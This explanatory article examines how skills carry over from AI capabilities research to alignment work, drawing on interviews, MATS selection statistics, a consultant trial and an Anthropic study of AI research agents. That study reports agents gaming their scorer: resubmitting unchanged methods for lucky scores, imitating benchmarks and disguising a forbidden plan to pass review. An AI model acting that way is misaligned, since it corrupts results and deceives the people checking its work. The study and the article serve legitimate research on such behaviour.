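# Skill transfer between AI capabilities research and AI alignment research

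## Capabilities research, alignment research and the people who do them

Capabilities research mainly aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Alignment research mainly aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Safety research includes alignment research as well as evaluations and other technical work to reduce harm from AI. Many people in safety research first trained to make AI systems more capable, and some later return to that work. How well their skills transfer affects whom a safety team can hire and how long newcomers take to become useful. Direct evidence on this transfer is limited and comes mostly from interviews, selection data and surveys of former trainees.

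The work that produced GPT-3 is a clear example of capabilities research. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), in 2019 several of the company's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which showed that a model improves predictably as its developers enlarge it and train it on more data. Partly because of that result, the same team led the training of GPT-3, a language model with more than 173 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

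One example of an alignment project is Activation Oracles, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The researchers trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary English. They then tested the models in settings very unlike their training, for example by asking them to uncover misalignment that later training had introduced.

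Both projects involve much of the same work: preparing data, training language models and carefully measuring the results. Their goals differed, since the GPT-3 team wanted a more capable model and the Activation Oracles team wanted an accurate account of what a model had become.

### A disputed border

Few projects fall neatly on one side. In 2023 Anthropic sorted its own research into three groups: capabilities; "alignment capabilities", meaning new training algorithms that make systems more helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", meaning work to find out whether systems really are aligned and how well those algorithms perform. The company added that its capabilities work produces the models its alignment researchers study.

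Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, went further and called the whole distinction confused. *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are properties of AI systems, and that applying the terms to kinds of research causes trouble. One difficulty is that nobody can reliably sort research by its effects. Methods for supervising AI systems catch misbehaviour, but they can also produce better training data. Interpretability tools let researchers inspect a model and also get more capable behaviour from it, and training on human feedback makes models both more obedient and more competent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, kept some of its mathematical work on agents secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

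Ngo's next objection is that researchers disagree about which effects to count as good. Those who think alignment is very hard tend to regard most existing safety work as useless or even harmful, so they will not agree with more optimistic colleagues. He also pointed out that most machine learning research is neither capabilities nor alignment research, as people worried about advanced AI use those terms, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far. Ngo called this "applications research" and warned that there is so much of it that headcounts of "capabilities researchers" are misleading. A machine learning engineer recruited into safety may therefore never have worked on general capabilities.

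Ngo proposed replacing the old distinction with a grid that has two axes. One axis runs from improving a model's average performance to preventing its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. The other runs from making things work, through studying what models do, to studying the cognition behind what they do. The table gives his central examples, with a short explanation of each.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
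|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (larger models, more data) | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause failure) |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science (how training algorithms behave) | Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check) | AI control (preventing harm even from an unsafe system) |
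| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability (looking for human-defined concepts in a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's parts) | Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents) |

Under this scheme, capabilities research is whatever lies near the top left corner and alignment research is whatever lies near the bottom right, with a spectrum between them. Ngo conceded that where each subfield belongs is subjective. A reviewer commenting on the essay added that alignment has two parties, and that the field needs to study people, who are often unsure of their own preferences, as well as machines. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) listed "alignment research" among the concepts he finds too vague or confused for clear thinking about advanced AI.

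Defining alignment and capabilities research by their main aims can obscure the skills the work requires. An engineer who trains a frontier model so that colleagues can study its safety has an alignment aim but does a capabilities job. For questions about skill, the job matters more than the motive. Ngo's grid is useful here, though he didn't design it for this purpose, because it describes what the work is like. He compared worst-case research with computer security, where building highly secure systems takes different skills from ordinary software engineering. If the comparison holds, researchers should have more to learn the further they move from the grid's top left corner. This hypothesis is based on a classification of research, so it still needs to be tested with evidence about researchers.

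### Areas of work and roles

Four areas of safety work differ enough to be discussed separately. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers try to explain why a system behaves as it does in terms people can understand, sometimes by analyzing individual neurons and other small components.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. *AI safety technical research*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, distinguishes tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities from tests of whether it would cause harm in practice.

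Oversight covers methods for judging and correcting an AI system's work, including work that people cannot easily check. In one approach, a model writes critiques of difficult answers to help the person rating them.

Conceptual alignment researchers define the problems of alignment and reason about them through argument or mathematics, with little or no experiment. They might propose a property that any safe algorithm should have, then look for algorithms that have it or for ways to check whether a given system does. 80,000 Hours notes that this area has fewer jobs than experimental work, especially for people who do not lead projects.

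Within each area, a research engineer mainly builds and runs the experiments, while a research lead mainly decides which questions to ask and how to read the results. According to the same guide, research engineers and other contributors to experimental work need to be very good at programming, whereas leads program less and need more theoretical understanding and more "research taste", the ability to pick questions and experiments that turn out to be worth doing. The vast majority of leads hold a doctorate. Job titles do not follow this division neatly, however. When Anthropic advertised for a research engineer on alignment science, it sought someone who could pass as "both a scientist and an engineer".

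### What safety employers wanted in 2024

MATS, a research fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, tried to find out which of these abilities employers lacked. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff held 31 interviews, each lasting 30 to 120 minutes, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. The resulting study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024; "yams" is a forum pseudonym), describes three types of safety worker.

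Connectors link theory to experiment by choosing experiments based on original ideas about how advanced AI might behave. They usually take a long time to produce anything influential. The study's examples are Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Some have less conceptual grounding than connectors, though they can develop strong research taste through the volume of work they do. Ethan Perez is the study's central example. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work managing and supporting others. The categories are loose, and experienced people often fit more than one.

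Demand for the types varied with the employer:

| Employer | Order of preference | Reason interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators, then amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments, and questions that nobody has yet turned into experiments |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine learning engineers | The founder already supplies the vision, and the founders can usually manage so small a team |
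| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then iterators | Growing need for management of people and projects, most marked at about 20 staff |
| Independent research, as funders see it | Iterators, then connectors | Funders want work on a few promising directions, not many speculative new ones |

Academics also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. Nearly everyone else had little interest in hiring connectors, except experienced researchers with a record of influential ideas. One interviewee said the field already had many "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

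The study's findings on outside hiring are the most relevant to skill transfer. Organisations would find it "nearly impossible" to hire a connector for AI safety from the general population, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is doing a great deal of it, preferably in argument with others in the field. Iterators are easier to find outside the field. Almost all have first proved themselves elsewhere, often as engineers in industry or academia, but they can still need six months or more of further training because the work requires deep domain knowledge. Amplifiers are plentiful, and safety organisations often succeed with recruits who have had little contact with the field.

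These are impressions, and yams and colleagues published them as a distilled consensus without counts, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 31 people held any given view. The six-month figure is an estimate, and the study has no record of how particular recruits progressed. It concentrates on experimental research, where most of the jobs were, and leaves out governance organisations for lack of data. MATS also has a stake in the subject, since it selects and trains the people in question. Its research phase lasted only ten weeks, and its staff preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there", so its success in placing them is weak evidence of how hard it is to retrain someone from the beginning.

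One reader of the study objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a fair point, since new organisations tend to form around connectors. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were the team's most important vacancy and that the study undervalued research engineers, who had been essential to one of the team's main papers. The study's lead author saw no conflict, arguing that a research engineer does roughly the same job as an iterator and that each new manager makes room for five to ten more iterators.

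These findings describe needs in one particular year, and interviewees disagreed about future needs. When MATS interviewed 23 people in late 2025, employers still preferred iterators, but most technical organisations by then expected connectors to become more valuable within two years.

### Three layers of skill

Dividing skill into three layers makes the gap between the types easier to understand. General technical skill includes programming, training models, managing data and computing power, and basic statistics. Knowledge of a subfield covers its methods, tools, literature and known mistakes. Judgement about what matters includes research taste and a sense of what each possible result would mean.

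General technical skill should carry over best, because both fields involve many of the same tasks. According to *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment*, many alignment tasks are typical of software and machine learning engineering, including writing and debugging complex code, using computing power and securing good training data.

Subfield knowledge is specific to what the subfield studies. A specialist in optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, knows a lot about training but may know very little about how to interpret the resulting model. Some problems occur in both fields. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide written partly to interest capabilities researchers in alignment, cites learning from scarce examples and coping with data unlike the training data. Newcomers have less to learn when a problem they already know reappears under another name. Other gaps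 in subfield knowledge take study and practice to close, and the six months that interviewees mentioned for iterators seem to be mostly for this.

The transfer of judgement is the hardest to predict, because people form judgement through feedback, and the feedback differs between the two fields. A capabilities researcher can often make a change, see how it affects a benchmark score, and repeat this many times. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, contrasts such "number-go-up" tasks with ordinary science, which he thinks much experimental alignment research resembles, and with conceptual research, which is checked mainly by people thinking about it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, also argue that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. Both works are about AI systems doing the research,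 but a human newcomer faces the same shortage of clear feedback.

Judgement formed in earlier work can even get in the way. An engineer who joins an evaluation team may build an excellent test within weeks but then read a 99 percent pass rate as good news, even though the test was meant to find the one percent of failures. According to Ngo, machine learning researchers were so used to specifying goals through reward functions, which score an agent's behaviour numerically, that giving an AI an instruction in English seemed to many of them a kind of category mistake.

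The layers also help explain the pattern in the 2024 interviews. Iterators bring general technical skill and must add subfield knowledge, while connectors depend on judgement that almost no outside job develops. Amplifiers rely chiefly on management, which moves easily between fields. Even so, yams and colleagues found that too few amplifiers were arriving from other fields to meet demand. People with transferable skills may still not move. The switching cost includes everything a person gives up or spends in changing field, including pay, seniority and standing as well as unused skill and retraining time.

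Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is how much of each layer carries over from capabilities research into interpretability, evaluations, oversight and conceptual work. The second is how hard it is to switch, judging by the moves people have made into safety research and back out of it.

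## Engineering and experimental skill

To count the people in consulting firms who could do technical AI safety work, *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) first defines an ideal candidate. This person can train a GPT-2-style language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code, find the cause when training goes wrong, read research papers and plan from them, and report progress clearly. None of these skills is specific to safety, and most competent engineers on a capabilities team would qualify.

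Being able to write and debug model code matters in safety projects because the experiments often change how a model trains or read out its internals. Bugs are also harder to notice in safety experiments than in capabilities experiments, where they tend to produce disappointing scores that prompt someone to investigate. A bug in a safety experiment can make a model appear never to misbehave, and researchers may not look for the bug because they were hoping for that result.

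Running large experiments means keeping many training runs going, repeating them from different random starting points and recording what happened in each. Safety researchers need this skill to separate real effects from luck and to catch behaviour that appears once in several thousand samples. How soon a newcomer at a large company can make changes depends on how well they can navigate a big codebase. The employers and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 named this skill as a common gap, along with judging whether a quick script is enough or the code has to last.

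Fast iteration lets a researcher abandon a bad idea within days. Research taste determines whether that speed produces useful research, and MATS's interviewees thought it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Some of it should carry over from capabilities work, such as a feel for which small-scale results will hold up in a larger model, but a sense of which failures are worth studying has to be learned outside that work.

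### Whom safety mentors choose

The most detailed data on how much safety researchers want each of these skills come from MATS (2026), a 10 May analysis of five cohorts of applications to the fellowship. Its provenance is weak, since it has no named author or peer review and is on a general web-hosting service instead of MATS's own domain. MATS does not appear to have published it anywhere else. It reads like an internal paper for staff planning the autumn 2026 selection, and a technical note ending "Saved to project memory" suggests that an AI coding agent helped produce it.

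MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort, the first with a central review. A language model screened them and passed 1,991. Language models then graded the applications against set criteria, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors. Mentors ranked 189 of these, and MATS made 126 offers, equal to 5.7 percent of all applicants. This page reports that 638 applicants to the empirical research track reached the mentors, while MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports 791, although both report that mentors ranked 147.

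On the empirical track, the following formula determined most of the places in the final stage:

- total score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Machine learning engineering therefore makes up 17.5 percent of the total, software engineering 10.5 percent and mathematics 7 percent. MATS also multiplies the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the work they have applied for, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant. An applicant who scores 80 out of 100 on everything would therefore get a total of 80 with directly relevant research experience, 74 with adjacent experience and 64 with distant experience. MATS doesn't discount engineering scores in this way. The formula's designers evidently expected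 engineering skill to transfer fully and research skill to transfer in part, but they chose the multipliers by judgement, not measurement.

After the formula was applied, mentors made their own choices. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates what influenced those choices in three fields. The weights come from a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, here whether at least one mentor in the field ranked the applicant.

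| Mentors' field | Applied | Ranked | Research skill | Machine learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 604 | 41 | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 699 | 60 | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| AI control and oversight | 627 | 59 | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

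A positive weight means that a higher score made selection more likely. For interpretability, applicants who scored one standard deviation above average in mathematics had about 3.2 times the odds of being selected compared with otherwise similar applicants with an average score. For control and oversight, the same difference in software engineering corresponded to about 1.6 times the odds.

Interpretability mentors mostly chose mathematicians with research experience. Oversight mentors preferred good software engineers with good soft skills. The choices of evaluation mentors are much harder to predict from these scores. The negative weight on soft skills may not reflect a real preference, since MATS warns that negative weights often result from overlapping predictors. MATS also describes mathematics as "strongly negative" for oversight mentors in its commentary, but its own table contradicts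 this. The table is more reliable, but it has no margins of error, and each regression used only about half the applicants because the rest lacked complete scores.

Machine learning engineering, the obvious strength of someone from a capabilities team, has a modest weight in all three fields. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that engineering's weight fell to the minimum allowed when the formula was refitted to match mentors' rankings as closely as possible. Most of the applicants mentors saw had already passed a filter in which engineering counted for more than any other technical ability, so the remaining differences may have mattered less. The result therefore suggests that engineering skill beyond a good standard helps an applicant little, not that the skill is unimportant. MATS tells prospective fellows that earlier machine learning experience is "helpful but not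 required", and that many successful fellows came from fields such as mathematics and physics.

These weights show whom mentors choose. There is much less data on whether those people then do well.

### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability before mentors saw them. Cohorts 7, 8 and 9 all took the same general coding assessment from the testing company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they got in and, for those who did, how mentors rated them during the programme.

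For admission, MATS reports the AUC, the chance that a randomly picked successful applicant scored higher than a randomly picked unsuccessful one. A useless test would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would have an AUC of 1.0.

| Cohort | Applicants with scores | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with scores and ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
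| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants who did better on the coding test were more likely to get into MATS, but once in they earned no better ratings. MATS calls this a robust finding and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. There are good reasons to doubt that the finding means coding ability has no bearing on safety research.

With samples this small, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.25 in either direction. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.23 to +0.05, so a sizeable positive correlation among the fellows is unlikely. The harder problem is that fellows are not a random sample of applicants.

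Statisticians call one part of this problem range restriction. If an organisation admits only high scorers, the people it admits have similar scores, and a test cannot tell similar people apart. Let *r* be the true correlation among all applicants, and let *u* be the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. When admission depends on the test score itself, the correlation among those admitted is:

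*u·r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²·*r*²)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.40 and admission halves the spread, so *u* is 0.5. The numerator is 0.20 and the denominator is √0.88, or about 0.94, so the correlation falls from 0.40 to about 0.21.

But MATS's mentors did not select on the coding test alone, so the spread probably shrank much less than that. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the admission rates and AUCs in the table imply that the spread shrank by only 6 to 13 percent. A true correlation of 0.40 would then fall to about 0.36 at worst, so the narrower spread cannot explain the null result by itself.

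Selection could also make better coders appear to perform worse, even if coding skill improves performance. Mentors will admit a weak coder who has other strengths, and a strong coder who lacks them. Suppose applicants are marked out of ten for coding and for research judgement, mentors admit anyone whose marks total at least ten, and performance in the programme equals the coding mark plus twice the judgement mark. Three applicants who just qualify, with coding and judgement marks of 8 and 2, 5 and 5, and 2 and 8, would perform at 12, 15 and 18 respectively. The best coder of the three performs worst, even though each extra coding mark raises performance by one.

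The size of this effect in MATS's data depends on things nobody has measured, but a rough calculation is possible. Take cohort 9's admission rate and AUC. Assume that coding is unrelated to applicants' other strengths, and that those strengths have a correlation of 0.40 with mentors' ratings. The expected results are:

| True correlation of coding with ratings, all applicants | Correlation among admitted fellows |
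|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.21 |

MATS's results fit the first two rows but are hard to reconcile with the last. A strong link between the coding test and mentors' ratings is therefore unlikely, but a modest one could exist without showing up in the fellows' data.

Mentors' separate ratings of each fellow hint that they did trade one strength for another, accepting some strong coders who knew or cared less about safety. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Coding scores had almost no relation to domain skill or execution in any cohort. Their correlation with commitment was −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, and with safety knowledge it was −0.18, −0.33 and +0.05. MATS describes these figures as small and inconsistent, but such a trade would produce this pattern.

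The ratings are also coarse. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the middle half of fellows in each cohort scored between roughly 6.4 and 8.25 out of ten. A single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the four parts of the rating, so a mentor who liked a fellow tended to rate them higher on every part. Such ratings could easily hide differences in engineering skill. MATS also gave applicants who cheated on the test a score of zero. Mentors had reason to reject them for cheating, so this scoring may have made the test look better at predicting admission than it was.

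Another comparison shows how little scores predict once applicants have been selected. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a group of projects within MATS and give applicants a separate five-hour research engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* covers the 87 people who completed it in 2026. Their scores on a newer version of the CodeSignal test had a correlation of only 0.15 with their work-test results, and their overall application scores had a correlation of 0.05. Both intervals include zero. If one engineering test barely predicts another in this group, its failure to predict a mentor's general impression is weak evidence about engineering skill.

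Mentors seem to have valued coding skill. MATS advanced 14 applicants with low overall scores to the final stage because of their coding scores, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors ranked none of the 14 weakest applicants who advanced in the normal way. The groups are tiny, and this too is evidence of whom mentors preferred rather than how well applicants performed.

A general coding score is a poor way to choose among people who have already passed several rounds of selection. MATS's wording suggests a broader conclusion, but mentors don't take people who can't code, so nobody has tested what would happen if they did.

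Other information in the application predicts mentors' ratings somewhat better, though how much better is unclear. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined features such as education, coding score and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' marks for research independence and publications. Its text states that these features explain under 25 percent of the variation in ratings in every cohort, but its table gives 8, 34 and 26 percent for cohorts 7, 8 and 9, so the claim is wrong for two of the three. The table's figures are probably too high, because a model with many features and few people fits some noise. Six features with no real connection to performance would appear to explain about 11 percent of the variation among the 55 people in cohort 9. On any of these figures, most of what determines a mentor's rating of a fellow does not appear on the application.

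MATS has also tried to test research taste directly, with a test taken by about 400 applicants in the final stage of its 2026 selection. MATS found that adding the first part of the test to the overall score improved the prediction of mentors' rankings by 0.05 in AUC, compared with 0.01 for the coding test, but the intervals for both estimates include zero. Ratings for that cohort did not yet exist in May 2026, so it is unknown whether the taste test predicts good work.

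### A three-day trial for outside engineers

Selection data come from people who already wanted to work on safety. Schons and colleagues came closer to testing transfer directly by giving engineers from outside the field a safety task and grading the result. The study received money from Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety work.

They first estimated how many suitable people there were. From 2,121 organisations they identified 403 that offered machine learning consulting, with a total of about 3.27 million employees. Using LinkedIn profiles, keyword filters and language models, they estimated that about 1,100 of these employees met their definition, with an 80 percent interval from roughly 250 to 3,200. The method relies on what people write about themselves. It also gave some implausible results when the team tested it on well-known AI companies, including an estimate of nine machine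 learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees.

For the trial they approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside the 403. Twenty applied and eight took part, in July and August 2025. Each company assigned the equivalent of two full-time people for three days. The task concerned unlearning, which means making a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as how to cause harm. Teams had to write a method around an existing unlearning algorithm to remove the knowledge in stages, and fit it into a research codebase they had not seen before. They also sent daily updates and wrote up their results.

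Two machine learning researchers scored each submission independently. Technical correctness counted for 40 percent, experimental rigour for 25 percent, and code quality and communication for 15 percent each, with a bonus of up to 10 percent for extra ideas. Three companies scored above 90 percent and earned a recommendation for technical safety work. Two scored between 50 and 70 percent and earned a conditional recommendation. The other three scored below 50 percent.

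For comparison, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, helped run AI agents on the same task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made eight attempts each, and every attempt scored between 30 and 40 percent. Most of the agents wrote a reasonable implementation and a coherent report, but only a few completed any unlearning, and none ran the final evaluation.

The three top scores show that some engineers who were not required to have a safety background can do good work on a safety codebase within days. How common such engineers are is unclear. With five successes out of eight, the true success rate among similar companies could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 91 percent, and the companies had volunteered and presumably sent capable staff. Schons and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group of researchers from AI companies or universities. It is therefore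 unknown whether a safety specialist would have scored higher or finished in one day.

The task also left out most of what makes research hard, because somebody else had already decided that unlearning was worth studying, chosen the method and specified what to build. Even the most competent companies told the team that they preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and own the research direction, which in effect made them iterators looking for a connector.

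### Research and production work at frontier companies

The companies that build the most capable models split safety engineering into two kinds of job, according to MATS's 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Researchers explore new ideas for making models safe. Production engineers build those ideas into the systems customers use, and must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

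Capabilities experience is probably most useful in the production jobs. These require senior software engineering skill, which usually takes years in industry to acquire, and the companies fill them largely from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems and standards. An engineer who moves from a capabilities team to a safety team in the same company keeps that knowledge. Interviewees thought that nobody could learn this work outside a frontier company, which puts fellowship graduates at a disadvantage. Outsiders have better prospects in the research jobs, especially if they have specific expertise such as evaluating language models.

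The interviews also suggest why good engineers can struggle to find jobs in safety. Organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, and each can guide only a few before the quality of supervision drops, so employers hire people who need little supervision. They rely above all on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who has. An engineer from a capabilities team may have excellent references that mean little to a safety employer who does not know the people giving them. Some interviewees doubted that even a three-month fellowship is long enough to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

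Interviewees said AI coding tools worsen the shortage rather than letting juniors fill it. Senior engineers notice when generated code is poorly designed and correct it, while juniors often accept it and accumulate tangled code that someone later has to rewrite. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with the research taste and strategic judgement to direct AI systems.

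These are impressions from a small number of people, mostly team leads, founders or hiring managers, so the claim that senior judgement is becoming more valuable comes largely from senior people. It may be true, but it needs support from people with less at stake.

### AI research agents and the value of skill

An experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, published in August 2026, provides some of that support and complicates the rest. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents the kind of experimental work that iterators do. An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had reported that agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The new study covered ten kinds of alignment failure, including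 deception, hallucination, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's results before trying again. The score was how much of the gap the new method closed between the original model and a perfect result. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count, and agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

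The human comparison group was 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in technical AI safety and had all published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison. The researchers each submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, so they could not improve it, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The team adds that the 28 may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who might have more time, resources and motivation.

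In the deception result, the size of the agents' lead depends heavily on whether they are compared with the average human researcher or the best one. Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85 percent of the gap, against an average of 20 percent for six human researchers. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

The later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), drops "reliably" from its title and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

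Given that limit, general technical skill is the most at risk of losing value of the three layers of skill. The agents did this kind of work, writing a training script, running it, reading the score and trying again, at a cost of about $4 an hour for the AI model, while Anthropic paid its human participants $150 an hour. Consultants comfortably outperformed agents at similar work in the summer of 2025, but that comparison used much older models and was a year old by the time Anthropic's study appeared.

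Knowledge of a subfield's published methods is also exposed to automation. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' proposals built on one technique from the literature. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 21 percent of the sycophancy gap, compared with 29 percent with it. Chen and colleagues ran each condition once, so these figures are only suggestive. If they hold, published knowledge is valuable, but agents can acquire it within hours, whereas a person changing fields may need months.

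One of the two kinds of judgement is choosing which method to try when the goal is already clear. Human guidance did not help with this in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well, which counts against the view that research taste as a whole will become more valuable. The experiment doesn't show whether human ideas help in general, because every run began with a survey of research that people had written.

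People made the other kind of judgement, which is deciding what to measure. They chose the ten failures and validated the benchmarks before any agent started work. The choice mattered because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that they learn slowly when a failure appears only after days of activity. Bowkis and colleagues warn that when research is hard to check, its results may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that a model is safe.

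For someone coming from capabilities research, the skill that transfers most easily is therefore also the one that AI agents are making less valuable. But part of an experimenter's judgement should keep its value, because somebody has to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the benchmark, or it disguised a forbidden plan so that the plan would pass review. People who have spent years comparing models on benchmarks know these problems well, since noisy scores and test questions that leak into training data distort capabilities results in the same way.

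## Interpretability

Interpretability researchers often train models much as capabilities researchers do, but they do so to explain another model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) looked for recognisable concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. Skills from capabilities research were enough for some parts of this project but not others.

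The researchers started from two hypotheses. The first is that a network represents each concept as a direction, called a feature, in the space of its activations (the numbers its neurons output). The second is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both are true, someone who inspects one neuron at a time will mostly see mixtures of unrelated concepts and needs a way to separate the features.

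### From activations to a tested feature

The team first ran text through Claude and saved the activations from its middle layer. Saving activations is routine for anyone who has handled training data, but choosing which ones to save takes some knowledge of interpretability. The team chose the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, partly because its small size reduced the computation needed. They chose the middle of the network because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

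Next they trained a sparse autoencoder, a two-layer network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features. For activations *x*, the autoencoder gives every feature *i* a strength *fᵢ* and then rebuilds the activations from the features' directions *dᵢ*:

- *fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ* · *x* + *cᵢ*)
- *x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ* *dᵢ*

Training adjusts *w*, *c*, *d* and *b* to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the saved activations:

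- loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ* ‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, which pushes the features to account for what is actually in Claude. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time. It adds up the strengths of all the active features, each multiplied by the length of its direction, and multiplies the total by *λ*, which the team set at 5. An extra feature with a strength of 2 and a direction of length 1 therefore adds 10 to the penalty, so using it lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than 10. If the penalty left out the lengths, the autoencoder could halve it without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

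Nearly all of this is ordinary machine learning. Templeton and colleagues treated it as "a standard machine learning problem" and used scaling laws to decide how to split computing power between more features and longer training. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. But in the largest autoencoder, about 65 percent of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. It had 32 times as many features as the smallest autoencoder but only about 11 times as many live ones. An engineer from a capabilities team would see this as a training problem and have some idea how to approach it.

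That engineer might be less prepared to judge whether the features mean anything, which a low loss does not guarantee. The team had no gold-standard measure of feature quality, and used the loss because low-loss runs tended to produce features that people could interpret.

Researchers then had to work out what the features represented. In one case, they noticed a feature that was active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, and the feature was active there too. They then put "rihgt" in an English sentence to see whether the feature detected misspellings in general, but it stayed inactive. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so they concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code. Engineers reason this way when they debug,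 but in interpretability this reasoning is the main work, and each new example has to be capable of proving the current explanation wrong.

Nobody can check millions of features by hand, so the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it, using about 1,000 examples for each of four features. The descriptions fitted well when activations were strong. The team had more trouble measuring whether a feature activates every time its concept appears.

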